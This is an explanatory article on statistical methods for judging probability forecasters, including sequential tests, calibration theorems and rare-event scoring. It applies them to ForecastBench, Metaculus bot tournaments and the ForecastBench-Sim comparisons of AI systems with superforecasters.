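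Dominus tested 527 entries on ForecastBench against the market price. For 437 of them, the 95% interval included only results worse than the market's. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance, and two did: the superforecasters and a system by the company Cassi AI. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no entry was significantly better than the market and 442 were significantly worse.

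Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention because it ranked high on the same leaderboard.

The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of entrants. With 527 entrants, a difference of 0.017 and a spread of 0.10, this raises the required number of questions from 270 to about 780. Metaculus avoids the correction because it tests only one AI team, which it chooses using separate questions.

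### Tests for people who keep looking

Checking repeatedly can also produce false winners. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions. An analyst who checked after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions, and stopped at the first significant result, wrongly declared a given forecaster better 12% of the time instead of 5%. With more checks, the error rate rose to as much as 15%.

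Henzi and Ziegel solve this with *e-values*, which work like a gambler's winnings. Suppose Ann forecasts 40% on every question and Bob forecasts 60%. Under the Brier score, Ann does at least as well as Bob on average if the true chance is 50% or less. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against Ann at odds that would be fair if the chance were 50%. The gambler's money grows by 20% each time the event happens and shrinks by 20% each time it doesn't.

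If Ann is at least as good as Bob on every question, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check after every question and declare Bob better as soon as the money reaches $20. If Bob's 60% is right, the money grows by about 2% per question on average, so reaching $20 takes roughly 150 questions.

A win for Bob in this test shows only that he was better on some questions. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who is much worse from Monday to Saturday but slightly better on Sundays could eventually win. They instead calculate a *confidence sequence* for the average difference in score, which gives an interval after each question. There is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to its question.

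One study compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day would need 27 years to make that many.

An analyst who wants to be able to check the results at any time needs more data than one who checks once, on a fixed date. With the simplest of Choe and Ramdas's formulas, the interval is at least 1.5 times as wide as for a single check, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many questions. But the analyst can stop early if the difference is large. In Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts at four European airports, between 9% and 27% of the data would have been enough for strong evidence in some cases.

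*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test calibration in the same way. When events are rare, even these tests provide little evidence until some of the events occur, and *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) treats the number that occur as the real sample size.

### Passing a test without knowledge

Calibration tests have another weakness that more data can't fix. Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses no knowledge of the weather, yet it passes them by steering its errors toward zero as the outcomes arrive. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that every test that reliably passes forecasters who know the true chances can also be passed without knowing them. Suppose anyone who reports the true chances has at least a 95% probability of passing a test of $T$ forecasts, whatever those chances are.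 As in Hart's proof, the minimax theorem then gives a single randomized strategy that uses no knowledge of the true chances and passes with at least 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes.

Luck matters less over a longer record, so the tester can set a stricter standard, but the ignorant forecaster can meet that standard too. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing" because the forecaster knows the test and chooses its forecasts to pass it.

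Later theorems, summarized in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), extended the result to tests with no fixed length. They cover every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test outside this class that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but the tester must also know what the forecaster would have said after events that never happened. With an AI forecaster, the tester could in principle find this out by running it on invented histories, but the theorem concerns infinite sequences and doesn't give a usable number of questions.

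Assumptions about the questions also help. Sandroni and Shmaya constructed a test for *exchangeable* outcomes, whose order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The only forecasts the test uses are those actually made, but an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing it.

It also matters whether the forecaster sees outcomes along the way. The models that Li and colleagues tested didn't, so they couldn't adjust their forecasts to bring their errors toward zero. They could still have looked calibrated by guessing the base rate and repeating it for every question.

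### Comparing rivals and scoring accuracy

Comparing rival forecasters makes ignorance easier to detect. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann correctly puts the chance of rain at 80% on some days and 20% on the others, while Bob says 50% every day. Both pass a calibration test when tested separately. But on the days when Ann says 80%, it rains 80% of the time, so Bob's 50% is clearly too low. Theorists have proved that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass such a joint test if one of the rivals knows the true chances. If all the rivals are ignorant, the test may not reveal it.

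The Brier score also distinguishes Bob from Ann, since she averages 0.16 and he averages 0.25. With a spread of about 0.24, a reliable comparison takes only around 60 questions. But nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses, so that score doesn't prove ignorance. A tester who wants to pass everyone who knows the true chances therefore can't set a fixed passing score much below 0.25, and has to compare forecasters on the same questions.

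Paying forecasters by results doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract that pays based on outcomes, which informed forecasters should accept and ignorant ones should refuse. If the forecasters can't learn anything more after signing, an earlier impossibility theorem still applies.

An ignorant forecaster can also copy a good one. Metaculus therefore hides the forecasts of bots and professionals from each other while its questions are open. ForecastBench, by contrast, shows entrants in its main tournament an earlier market price for each question it takes from a prediction platform. Dominus compares ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without this price, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price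 would have scored about 71.

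## How do the records of people and AI systems compare with the worst case?

The US Weather Bureau began publishing a percentage chance of rain nationwide in 1965, and its forecasters soon had some of the longest calibration records in any field. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision analyst Robert Winkler examined about 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over the four years to June 1976. At every probability from 0% to 100%, it rained about as often as forecast, and the match was closer in the later years. For a record of that length, Hart's bound on the average error is 3.4 percentage points.

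A long record doesn't show how soon the forecasters reached this standard. Murphy and Winkler's temperature experiments are more informative, because the forecasters didn't give probability ranges for temperature in their daily work. Each forecaster gave one range with a 50% chance of containing the temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. In an experiment with 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the 50% ranges 45% of the time and inside the 75% ranges 73% of the time. With that many forecasts, chance alone would produce gaps of about four points, and Hart's bound is 20 points.

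Feedback can improve forecasts within a year. From 1980 to 1982, Murphy and Harald Daan had forecasters at Zierikzee in the Netherlands give probabilities for wind, visibility and rain. In the first year the probabilities were generally too high. The forecasters then received an analysis of their errors, and their second-year forecasts were better calibrated and more accurate.

### Superforecasters

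The Good Judgment Project had far fewer outcomes to learn from. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers in its tournament made about a million forecasts on roughly 500 questions, on subjects such as elections, wars and exchange rates. The project named roughly the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters. The superforecasters' stated probabilities were within a few percentage points of the observed frequencies over most of the range, while Hart's bound for 500 forecasts is 13 points.

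A million forecasts on 500 questions provide only 500 outcomes. If 200 people put the chance of an election win at 70%, one result settles all 200 forecasts. With 500 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average error of about 4.5 points by chance. The tournament therefore can't show that superforecasters are calibrated to within one or two points.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the forecasters' precision in another way, by rounding 888,328 of the project's forecasts to coarser scales. This made the forecasts less accurate, and superforecasters' forecasts lost more accuracy than most. If a superforecaster's 63% meant only "about 60%", rounding it wouldn't have made it less accurate.

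Training had a modest but lasting effect. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a course that took less than an hour and covered base rates and common errors of judgment. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.

### Why ordinary events are easier

Unlike the opponent's choices in the theorems, the weather in Chicago did not depend on the forecasters' past errors. Similar weather also recurs, so a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain before a certain kind of cold front, but sees rain only half the time, has a chance to correct the mistake within weeks.

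Weather forecasters also have records from before their first forecast. Twenty Julys contain 620 days, and if it rained on 30% of them, the standard error of that base rate is about 1.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because wet days come in clusters. Still, a newcomer who says 30% every day in July is probably calibrated to within several points before seeing how any of their own forecasts turn out. A forecaster in the worst-case theorems can't rely on earlier records this way, since past frequencies may be useless for predicting what comes next.

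Political and economic questions recur less exactly, but they have base rates too. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", compared with about 70% on the main site. Someone who knew only the site's figure and gave every event a 30% chance would have had a calibration error of about three points, but still a poor Brier score of 0.22. Metaculus also reminds its own bots, in their standard prompt, that the world usually changes slowly.

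### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.

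The superforecasters and the recent AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) contrasted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that at the start of 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 in overall Brier score. The best model had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so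 the paper extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

Two very different systems were tied for second place at that time. xAI gave its Grok model a question and ordinary search tools, and averaged eight forecasts. The company Cassi built a pipeline that breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

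AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters overall. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

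ForecastBench now publishes its results as a *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In August, Cassi's index on market questions was 76.6 and the superforecasters' was 75.6, a difference of about 0.005 in Brier score. Confirming a difference that small would take more than a thousand questions that both had forecast, and they had none in common.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July results in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He thought general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems.

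### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Its *head-to-head score* on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 50% and the bots 40%, the bots score −22. An average score therefore also gives the typical ratio between the two probabilities, which is in the last column of the table. (For numerical questions, the ratio compares probability densities.)

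| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1.2% lower |
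| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, and the interval in the last row comes from that p-value. The professionals may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the bots, but a gap like the one a year earlier is very unlikely.

By these scores, a no-regret guarantee would have helped more in 2025 than in 2026. Over the 93 questions of April to June 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by about 18.6 nats in total log score. Someone who couldn't tell which team was better could have combined their forecasts with exponential weights and trailed the better team by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, if each outcome had arrived before the next question. In spring 2026, the bots trailed by only about 1.2 nats over 99 questions, so choosing the wrong team would have mattered little.

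The professionals had the advantage of having three days for each question and being able to see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see anyone else's forecasts, but their makers could switch to newer models during the season.

The overall result in spring was close. According to Metaculus, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these figures are very uncertain.

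Individual professionals still beat individual bots more often than you would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

The Metaculus Cups are open tournaments in which bots compete with anyone who signs up. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a bot from Preseen, an AI company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans. That Cup had only about fifty questions, so luck had a large effect on the rankings, as Scott Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are less strict than comparing the same people and bots on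 every question.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with people who took part once, in July 2024. The 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In the original project's randomized trials, teams consistently outperformed individuals, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do together.

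The human benchmark has an advantage as well. It is the median of many people's forecasts, as a reader pointed out in reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the people whose forecasts it combines. Many AI entries also combine several forecasts, but some are a single model's answers.

Metaculus's results best answer the objection about age, since its professionals are current and can confer. In July, Good Judgment cited these tournaments in its favor because the professionals had led by a large margin in every one reported by then. Six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result.

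ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty might also have favored one side. It works well only if a forecaster's lead over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the lead varies and is largest when the market price is near 50%. The superforecasters had more questions with middling prices and fewer with extreme ones, but the effects of this nearly cancel, so correcting for their mix of questions changes their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

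Brier Index figures from different dates are harder to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. The index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions before computing it, and that average had risen. Comparing the superforecasters' April figure with Cassi's 76.6 in August would therefore wrongly suggest that they were still well ahead.

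### Many attempts and easy data

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." New AI entries arrive every two weeks, while the superforecasters have a single score. In that February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Some who gave early dates thought the benchmark's design would help AI.

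Luck could more easily explain one high-ranking system than several. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, but some came from the same company and probably made similar errors. Metaculus largely avoids the problem by testing only one bot team.

The dataset questions suit machines. Estimating how often a share price rises by a given amount in ten days requires looking up a long series and counting, which a program can do for hundreds of questions. Market questions are supposed to require more judgment, but Good Judgment points out that two of the institute's own examples can be answered from databases: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The bots' better scores on Metaculus's numerical questions are consistent with this.

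This limits what the scores show about questions with little data, but it doesn't disprove the skill. A year earlier, De Neufville thought that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now believes that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and he estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

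### Do AI systems know more than the market?

ForecastBench shows its entrants market prices that are ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but a system could still score well by repeating them. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than adjust the market price.

Cassi's system openly uses the market price. If its own forecast is far from the market's, a language model reviews the difference and may change the forecast. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But a system that only copied prices would have an adjusted score of zero at best, and Cassi's is better, at −0.022, so unless that lead is luck, the system adds something to the market's forecast.

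The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price is weak evidence of copying. In one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price.

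A better test is whether combining a forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. A forecaster can pass this test and still be less accurate than the market. Suppose the market prices a group of events at 60%, but the true chance is 70% for half of them and 50% for the other half. A forecaster who says 85% for the first half and 35% for the second is off by 15 points on each event, while the market is off by 10. Averaging the forecaster's number with the market price gives 72.5% for the first half and 47.5% for the second, which is off by only 2.5 points.

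The system described in *AIA Forecaster* passes such a test. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting company Vaticinus, is more negative about language models in general. It covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that the models add close to no information, and that the amount hasn't grown as models have become larger. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added about ten times as much or more.

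Both results may be right. *AIA Forecaster* describes a specialized system in which several agents choose their own searches, and it reports that search quality strongly affects forecast quality. The human result comes from a single round, so it is less certain than the size of the difference suggests.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at times below 90%.

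The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence of skill. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the log score by only 0.08. If the Fed had not cut rates, the log penalty for the 100% forecast would have been infinite.

### Calibration of AI forecasters

AI systems that score as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench may still differ from them in calibration. A steady error of five percentage points would account for only about a seventh of the superforecasters' lead at the start of 2026.

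ForecastBench has too little data from superforecasters to show whether they or the AI systems are better calibrated on market questions. Some AI entries have about 3,000 resolved market questions. With ten bins, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 1.8 points for those entries, compared with about 13 points for the superforecasters, who have 57 questions.

Developers disagree about which way AI forecasters err. *AIA Forecaster* reports that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps because companies train them to answer cautiously. A model might forecast 60% when 85% would be right, or 95% when the outcome is already certain. The first error adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score and the second adds 0.0025. To correct for this caution, the paper's system applies Platt scaling as its last step, which moves its forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

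Cassi applies no such correction because it finds that current models are already broadly well calibrated. De Neufville has seen AI systems that are sometimes too confident, which is the opposite of hedging. The three older models that Spiro tested gave probabilities that were too high on average, and pushing forecasts away from 50% doesn't fix that kind of error. The models, prompts and questions all differ between these reports, so a correction that suits one system can harm another. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the field, still listed calibration as a frequent problem.

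### A frozen model is not an online learner

The worst-case guarantees apply to forecasters that change their forecasts in response to their own errors. A language model usually stays fixed after training. Xu and colleagues explain that examples or search results can change the model's input but not its *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

If a frozen model gives a 10% chance to a type of event that happens 20% of the time, its calibration error on these events is 0.1 per forecast, whether it has answered 100 questions or a million. Hart's bound doesn't apply to it. Random variation between the model's answers doesn't help either, because the randomness in the theorems depends on which past forecasts were too high or too low.

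An AI system with a search tool may read about the outcomes of earlier questions, and its developer could add its full record to the prompt. The model might then correct itself, but no theorem guarantees that it will. New versions may also be better calibrated, and Metaculus's bot makers can replace their models mid-season. This improvement depends on the developers' judgment, so the worst-case bounds don't cover it.

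A developer can get a guarantee by adding an algorithm that corrects the model's forecasts. The recalibration method of Hu and colleagues needs about 8,000 resolved questions to guarantee a calibration error of 0.05, assuming constants of 1. The AI entries with the most market questions on ForecastBench had 3,076 resolved questions from 33 rounds. At that rate, reaching 8,000 would take about 86 rounds, or more than three years with a round every two weeks. The developer would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. The guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the original forecasts change, but corrections learned from an old model might not suit a new one.

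Low regret is easier to guarantee than calibration, and the frozen models can serve as the experts. If a user can't decide between an AI system and a team of superforecasters, Vovk's algorithm can combine their forecasts so that the total Brier score is at most 0.35 worse than the better one's, or 0.005 per question after 70 questions. If the two differ by 0.005 per question, finding out which is better could take around 1,300 questions. But the user would need both forecasts for every question, and Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

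## What can a track record show about rare events?

Guarantees and average scores cover all of a forecaster's questions together, but the user may care mostly about a few of them. Suppose a forecaster combines 100 experts over 1,000 questions, and five of the questions are about disasters. For general losses between 0 and 1, the bound on total regret is 48. The forecaster can lose at most 5 on the disaster questions, so the bound still holds if the forecaster is completely wrong about all five and the best expert is completely right.

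The tighter bounds also allow serious failures. Under the Brier score, total regret is at most 2.3, so the forecaster could fail completely on two of the five disasters. Under the log score it is at most 4.6 nats, so the forecaster could give one disaster a probability 100 times lower than the best expert did, or give each of the five a probability 2.5 times lower. If the forecaster beats the best expert by 0.003 in Brier score on each of the other 995 questions, it can fail completely on all five disasters and still stay within the Brier bound.

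Calibration has the same problem. Hart's bound for 1,000 forecasts allows a total error of 100. Suppose the forecaster says 1% on 100 of the questions and five of those events happen. One event was expected, so this group adds only 4 to the total, or 0.004 per forecast, although the events happened five times as often as forecast. Even an error limit of 0.01 per forecast, which Hart's bound guarantees only after a million forecasts, can be met by a forecaster who says 0% every time. If 1% of all events happen, that forecaster's calibration error is 0.01 per forecast.

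### A separate guarantee for rare questions

A user can set the rare questions apart and run a second copy of the algorithm on them. The second copy has its own weights and its own bound. The benchmark is then the expert who does best on the rare questions, who may be mediocre on the others. For 100 experts, the regret bounds per rare question are these:

| Rare questions | General losses | Log score | Brier score |
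|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.068 | 0.0092 | 0.0046 |

Even the smallest of these figures is large for rare events. Forecasting 0% for an event with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. The Brier bound falls to that level after about 23,000 rare questions.

The second copy also doubles the bound on total Brier regret over all the questions, from 2.3 to 4.6, because each copy starts with equal weights and has to find its own best expert. The user must assign each question to a group before the outcome is known, so a group can be "questions about bank failures" but not "bank failures that happened".

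Calibrating forecasts of rare events separately takes far more forecasts. An error of half a percentage point is already large for rare events, and a $T^{2/3}$ bound with a constant of 1 guarantees an error that small only after eight million forecasts in the rare group. If every event has an independent 1% chance and the forecaster knows this, about 250 forecasts are enough to reach the same error.

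### Counting events

If an event has a chance $p$ on each of $n$ independent occasions, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$, which is below 5% when $p$ is above about $3/n$. A record without any events therefore shows only that the rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 100 years without a disaster, the yearly chance of one could still be almost 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 such years. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to computer simulations. An event that never happens in 1,000 runs may still have a chance of up to 0.3% per run.

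Telling two small rates apart takes more data. For a one-sided test that wrongly rejects the lower rate $p_0$ 5% of the time and detects the higher rate $p_1$ 80% of the time, the required number of independent questions is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

Telling a 10% event rate from a 20% rate takes about 70 questions, 1% from 2% about 800, and 0.1% from 0.2% about 8,000. In the last two cases, the tester would expect about eight events at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one. The evidence comes from the events, so when they are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many questions to collect the same number.

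Current records are too short to test forecasts of rare events reliably. The AI entries with the most data on ForecastBench have about 3,000 resolved market questions. Suppose one of them gave a probability of about 1% on 300 of these. We would expect three events if its forecasts are right and six if the true rate is 2%, but even at 2% there is a 15% chance of three or fewer. The superforecasters have only 57 market questions. If they had said 1% on all of them and no event had happened, the record would show only that the rate was below about 5%.

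These figures also assume independent questions. Bank failures cluster in crises, so a record of 800 bank-years provides much less evidence than 800 unrelated questions would.

### What an error costs at small probabilities

The next table shows how much a wrong forecast adds to the expected score, compared with forecasting the true chance. The log score is in bits (base-2 logarithms), so one bit is 0.69 nats.

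| True chance | Forecast | Added Brier score | Added log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0020 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% for a 1% risk about 120 times less than a forecast of 60% for a fair coin, while the log score penalizes the two errors similarly. Lee and colleagues use the log score for rare events because, when the true chance is between 0% and 5%, any forecast in that range has an expected Brier score within 0.0025 of the best possible.

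The log score also needs a lot of data. Suppose each event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. By the formula for comparing two forecasters on the same questions, showing that the first is better takes about 2,100 questions with the log score and 3,800 with the Brier score. Testing the second forecaster's claim directly takes fewer questions. In 300 questions there would be about three events, but if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be only a 4% chance of two or more.

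The table also shows that the Brier score penalizes a tenfold overstatement of a 1% risk 100 times as much as a tenfold understatement, and the log score five times as much. A user who fears a missed disaster more than a false alarm may want the opposite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a family of scores with an adjustable balance between the two errors. At one setting, a tenfold understatement is penalized nearly five times as much as a tenfold overstatement, but forecasters still do best on average by reporting the true chance. The paper also adds a small correction so that a forecast of exactly zero gets a large penalty instead of an infinite one.

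The choice of score can change which method ranks best. Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a small language model produces a particular word fragment, with true chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their new method usually did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

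### Why scoring only disasters rewards alarmists

Suppose 1,000 possible disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, and ten happen. A careful forecaster gives each disaster a 1% chance, while an alarmist gives each 50%.

| Average Brier score | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Only the ten disasters | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Someone who always said 100% would have a perfect score if only the ten disasters were counted. High forecasts hurt a forecaster's score only when nothing happens, so leaving out those cases removes the incentive to be honest. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Sebastian Lerch and others that showed this for extreme events in general. People can easily make the same mistake informally when they ask who predicted a crash without counting those forecasters' false alarms.

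An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the questions before the outcomes are known, for example by topic. Choosing them by the true probability of each event would also work, but nobody knows that probability for real events.

### Replaying a city 1,000 times

ForecastBench-Sim, from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by using simulated worlds. It tests forecasts of rare events in Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 game SimCity, where cities suffer earthquakes, floods, plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns.

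1. Run one of 15 cities without a mayor and pause it at game year 20 or 30.
2. Write a report with the city's current state, the history of measures such as population and crime, and the disasters so far.
3. Ask language models 25 yes-or-no questions about each of the next 3, 5, 7 and 10 years, such as whether there will be a meltdown.
4. Return to the paused city and continue it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a meltdown happens in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its estimated true chance is 1.2%.

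This gives 3,000 questions. In 940 of them, the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays, and the average true chance was 1.5%. A single continuation of each city would have produced only about 14 of these 940 events. Lee and colleagues can use the replays to calculate a forecast's expected score from the estimated chance, so the score depends much less on luck.

All 24 models overestimated the rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. Models that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, overestimated less. GPT-5.5 had the best (lowest) added log score, 0.048 bits, and the highest was 0.60. A simple base rate, the average chance of the same event over the same period in the other cities, scored 0.124 bits, and 16 models beat it. Forecasting 5% every time scored 0.035 bits, better than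 every model, but only someone who knew how Lee and colleagues had picked the questions would have known to choose 5%.

The size of the overestimate depended on how many questions each prompt contained. In a side experiment with eight models and five cities, forecasts of rare events were on average 15 percentage points too high when each prompt had one question and 7 points too high when it had 50. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single questions with exactly 0.65, the number in the prompt's example of how to format an answer. Removing every answer of 0.65 reduced the average penalty for single questions by about a seventh, so copying the example explains only part of the effect.

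### The effect of choosing questions by their true rarity

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also look like an alarmist in this test. Suppose the reports on 100 cities look alike, but the chance of a flood is 1% in half of the cities and 19% in the other half because of details that the reports leave out. The best forecast anyone could make from the reports is 10% for every city. If an evaluator keeps only the questions with a true chance of 5% or less, the average forecast is 10% and the average true chance is 1%, so the forecaster seems to exaggerate the risk tenfold.

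This problem affects the models in ForecastBench-Sim because they are given only a report, while the replays start from the complete state of the simulated city. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions by their true chance can penalize good forecasts. Their second test, on the strategy game FreeCiv, shows how large the effect can be. On 300 rare-event questions with an average true chance of 2%, the models' forecasts averaged 21%, and the base rate from other games averaged 17%. The base rate is a plain average of past frequencies and has no tendency to exaggerate, so most of the apparent exaggeration in FreeCiv probably comes from the choice of questions and the missing information.

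Nine of the 24 models beat the base rate on those questions, but those nine gave the lowest forecasts on everything. Low forecasts were a disadvantage on FreeCiv questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, and the models that ranked high on rare events tended to rank low there. A good score on a set of only rare events may therefore reflect a habit of forecasting low rather than an ability to recognize which events are rare.

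The 940 Micropolis questions also exclude 826 for which the event never happened in 1,000 replays. Some of those events may be impossible, while others may have a chance of 0.1%, since an event that rare fails to appear in 1,000 replays about 37% of the time. The test therefore gives little information about events much rarer than one in 1,000. Including the 826 questions would lower the average estimated chance from 1.5% to about 0.8%.

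An ordinary calibration test groups questions by forecast instead of by true chance, so the forecaster who says 10% for every city in the flood example would get a perfect score. The Micropolis result is in the same direction as the overpricing of cheap contracts on Kalshi, but it doesn't show that events happen less than 5% of the time when these models forecast 5%.

### When growth suddenly breaks

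Greater ability reduced the overestimates in Micropolis, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that it can also make forecasts worse. They asked the models for ranges instead of yes-or-no probabilities. For example, a model's 90th percentile for measles cases is the number that, according to its forecast, the count has a 90% chance of staying below. The score in effect adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold, so it depends on how far off the whole range is.

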